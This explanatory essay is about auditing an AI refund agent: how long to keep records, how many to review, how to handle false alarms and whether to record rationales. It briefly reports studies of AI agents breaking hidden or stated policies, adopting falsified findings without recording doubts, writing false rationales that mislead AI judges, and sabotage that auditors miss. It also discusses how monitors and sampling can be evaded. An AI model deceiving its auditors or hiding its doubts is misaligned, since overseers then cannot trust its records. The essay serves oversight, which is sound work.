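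Software should calculate the total from the original payments, because later steps can change how a payment is labelled. If somebody reclassified the second refund as a "goodwill credit", a total of refunds would fall back to $300. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must send any account with three or more exceptions to a more senior person. Software finds four exceptions on an account, but later steps correct an address, remove a duplicate claim and dismiss a small discrepancy. Each step has a defensible reason, but together they leave only one exception, so the account no longer has to be sent on. The problem can't be traced to a single step, because the order of the steps determines which one takes the count below three. The finding on order 4417 should likewise concern the order's total, not just the payment that happened to come second.

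A record of the facts an agent relied on won't include facts it never saw. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a staffing document that only HR and managers may read, but nothing the agent sees reveals this. In 60 test cases with such hidden facts, each of five models broke the relevant rule 54 to 59 times. An auditor with only the request and the file names would probably approve the sharing too. The harness should therefore copy the relevant facts from the company's own systems at the time of the decision, since somebody may later change a document's access label. For refunds, the most important such fact is how much the shop has already paid out on the order.

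The field for alternatives and doubts is harder to justify. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents, compares its decision record with an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests. The decision record contained answers to all six questions an auditor might ask, and the log contained answers to two. Two of the four questions missing from the log were about alternatives. But the system's designers chose the questions, and their software ranked the alternatives itself, whereas the refund agent would only describe what it had supposedly considered.

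Agents may also leave out doubts they have good reason to mention. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents assessed medical images and then received a false finding about them. The researchers divided the cases in which an agent adopted the false finding into eleven groups. In ten groups, no rationale mentioned any disagreement, and in the eleventh, 2 of 13 did. One agent had correctly described a normal diaphragm minutes before it agreed with the opposite. "None" in the doubts field is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to doubt, but an entry that records a doubt is worth reviewing early.

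### How long to keep each part

A record is useful for as long as somebody might need it to discover, investigate or argue about a violation:

retention period = time to surface + time to investigate + time to bring a claim

Suppose the shop checks its accounts once a year, an investigation takes three months, and a claim can follow up to two years later. The shop expects complaints about the wording of messages much sooner, usually within three months. These assumptions give three periods:

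| Part of the record | Surface | Investigate | Claim | Delete after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, rule versions, settings and approvals | 12 months | 3 months | 24 months | 39 months |
| Rationales, facts relied on and factual summaries | 12 months | 3 months | Only if a case is open | 15 months |
| Full transcripts | 3 months | 1 month | Only if a case is open | 4 months |

Opening a case must stop the deletion of everything linked to the order, or evidence with a shorter retention period would be lost during the investigation. The action records need the full 39 months because a claim may arrive when no case is open.

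If order 4417 comes to the auditor's attention after ten months, the transcript will be gone. She can still prove the $600 total and read the rationale. She can also see when the customer reported the second lamp, because the record includes that one line of the chat, but she can't check what else the customer said. Within four months, the shop would also have to review messages like the one about the dentist on Mill Lane.

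The four-month period is a compromise. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the violations still hidden come to light. The share still hidden after *t* days is then:

2^(−t/30)

If the shop deleted transcripts after 120 days, 6.25% of violations would still be undetected. Keeping transcripts for 240 days would cut this to about 0.4%, but would double the number of conversations in storage. A shop can't measure this rate from complaints alone, because they leave out violations nobody has noticed. It would have to check a sample of transcripts for those.

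Storage costs are small enough to ignore. The customer-service runs that Nagarajan and colleagues took from τ-bench had a median length of 3,600 tokens, or roughly 15 kilobytes of text. At 1,000 refunds a day, four months of transcripts would take up 1.8 gigabytes and 39 months about 17.6, so either would fit on a phone. The retention period matters much more for privacy. A thief who copied the archive would get 120,000 conversations if the shop kept four months of transcripts and 1.17 million if it kept 39. The shop would also have more to search in the longer archive whenever a customer asked it to erase her data.

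Nian and colleagues answer the objection that audit records are costly and invasive by recommending selective recording, redaction and encryption. They concede they haven't shown which of these methods keep enough detail for an audit. Separate retention periods avoid part of the problem, because the shop can delete most of the private text early without altering the payment records. Where the law sets a minimum, such as six months for the logs of a high-risk AI system, the shop would have to extend any shorter period.

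### How many records to check

A person or a model needs to read records only for rules that software can't check. Let *v* be the share of records that contain a violation and *q* the chance that the reviewer notices one. A randomly chosen record then exposes a violation with probability *vq*, and the number needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one is:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − vq)

If 1% of records contain a violation, a reviewer who notices every violation needs to check 299 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer who notices only half of them needs to check 598. If only 0.1% of records contain a violation, even a reviewer who notices every one needs to check 2,995. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses the same calculation for auditing AI research agents and gives a sample size of 459 for a 99% chance of detection at a 1% rate.

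A sample sized to catch one violation can show that a problem exists, but it is too small to find everyone affected. If a shop pays 365,000 refunds a year and breaks its rules in 1% of them, it has 3,650 violations, and the sample of 299 would contain about three.

False alarms make the work harder. Suppose the reviewer who notices half of the violations also flags 5% of compliant records, much as Claude did with Dai and colleagues' altered records. In 1,000 records, 10 of which contain violations, she would flag 5 violations and about 50 compliant records, so only about 9% of her flags would be correct. People can do worse on harder material. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if 1% of research projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of human auditors' flags would be correct.

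A second reviewer with the same error rates could reread the flagged records. If the two reviewers made their mistakes independently, about half of the remaining flags would be real, but they would cover only a quarter of all the violations. Two copies of the same model would probably share many mistakes, making the second reading even less useful. It is better to check each flag against evidence the first reviewer didn't have, such as the bank statement or the returned lamp.

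The shop must also choose between reading many records quickly and a few thoroughly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in drafts and could check a limited number of lines. It caught 32% of the errors with one check per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Put into the formula, with errors in 1% of records, these rates give:

| Checks per record | Records needed | Total checks |
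|---|---|---|
| 1 | 935 | 935 |
| 3 | 623 | 1,869 |
| 9 | 299 | 2,691 |

Quick checks of many records would take about a third of the effort of thorough checks to expose a problem. This estimate leaves out the time it takes to open each record, and the catch rates come from one model and 25 faulty drafts at each level. An auditor who has to establish whether one particular refund was proper still needs the thorough check.

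### Random samples, risky records and timed exercises

An auditor who knows which records are more likely to contain violations can find one by reviewing far fewer records than a random sample would require. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refunds break a rule, and 60 of those are among the 500 refunds on orders with more than one payment. The violation rate in that group is 12%, so a reviewer who recognizes every violation needs only 24 randomly chosen records from it for a 95% chance of finding one. The other 40 violations are spread over 9,500 refunds, and the reviewer would need 710 records from that group for the same chance.

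The shop may check only for the problems it expects. Ren and colleagues cite attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that reviewed only losing trades would miss at least half of the successful attacks. They suggest judging an agent's risk by what it does, including which tools it calls, how large its orders are and how often people override it. A shop could choose records using the same measures, but it should reserve part of its budget for a random sample. The shop can estimate the overall violation rate without further adjustment only from the random sample, and an agent or employee who learns the selection rules can't use them to avoid being picked at random.

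Neither kind of sample tests whether the shop can assemble the evidence for a case. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a timed exercise for this. An examiner names one recent decision, and the company has perhaps 72 hours to produce a file containing:

- the input, output, action and any human changes, all with times;
- the model, instructions and settings in force;
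- the main facts behind the decision, with their sources; and
- the person responsible, the checks made and any later changes.

An outsider should choose the case, since the shop would prefer a tidy one. An order from 14 months ago is a harder test than one from last week, because the transcript should be gone but the rationale and the facts should remain. If the shop can't produce the file, its records don't work, though it hasn't necessarily broken a rule. If it can, one case still shows little about how often the agent breaks rules.

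People may also fail an audit that their records pass. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. The shop could end its exercise by asking two managers separately whether the $500 limit applies to each payment or each order. If they disagree, it would be unfair to blame the agent for choosing one reading.

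### Whether to record rationales at all

The shop could log the actions without rationales. It would lose very little for the $500 limit, which software can check without them. A false rationale can mislead the people and models that read it, as *Gaming the Judge* found with AI judges. An auditor with no rationales at least knows that she has to examine the facts. Rationales also add text that may contain private details and that a company might carelessly use in training.

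The best reply is that agents often write down what they are doing wrong. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants mentioned the rule in about 96% of the cases where they broke it. In the *Unfinished-Bench* transcripts, office agents under orders to finish weighed the conflict in writing in 75% of their violations. Agents without such orders also did so in 61% of the runs in which they stopped, so such a passage doesn't by itself identify a violation.

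A company can still learn from the passage what to repair. In 20% of the violations, the agents justified their actions by saying that the tool would block anything wrong. If the refund agent believed this, the action record would show an ordinary payment, but the shop could see from the rationale that its agent was relying on a safeguard that didn't exist. The shop could then add the safeguard or correct the instructions.

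This evidence supports keeping the agent's reasoning more clearly than it supports keeping a short statement written for the file. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run each word through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the models' final answers did much worse than monitors that also read the reasoning. In some examples, the reasoning stated what had influenced the answer, but the answer left it out even though the researchers had asked for a brief explanation. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such omissions are. A one-line rationale could leave out the same information.

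For rules that software can check, the shop could reasonably record only the rule's version and the agent's reading of it. For the rule about identifying customers, it should require a rationale, because an auditor needs to know which details the agent thought were harmless. If the supplier provides a reasoning trace, the shop can leave it in the transcript and delete both after four months.

The shop can also test whether rationales help reviewers catch violations. It could plant 40 known violations among 400 compliant records, then give one group of reviewers the complete records and another group the same records without rationales. If the reviewers with rationales catch 30 violations and the others catch 22, with similar numbers of false alarms, the rationales are probably worth keeping. If the reviewers with rationales catch fewer because the rationales reassured them, the shop should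 hide the rationales until each reviewer has reached a first verdict.
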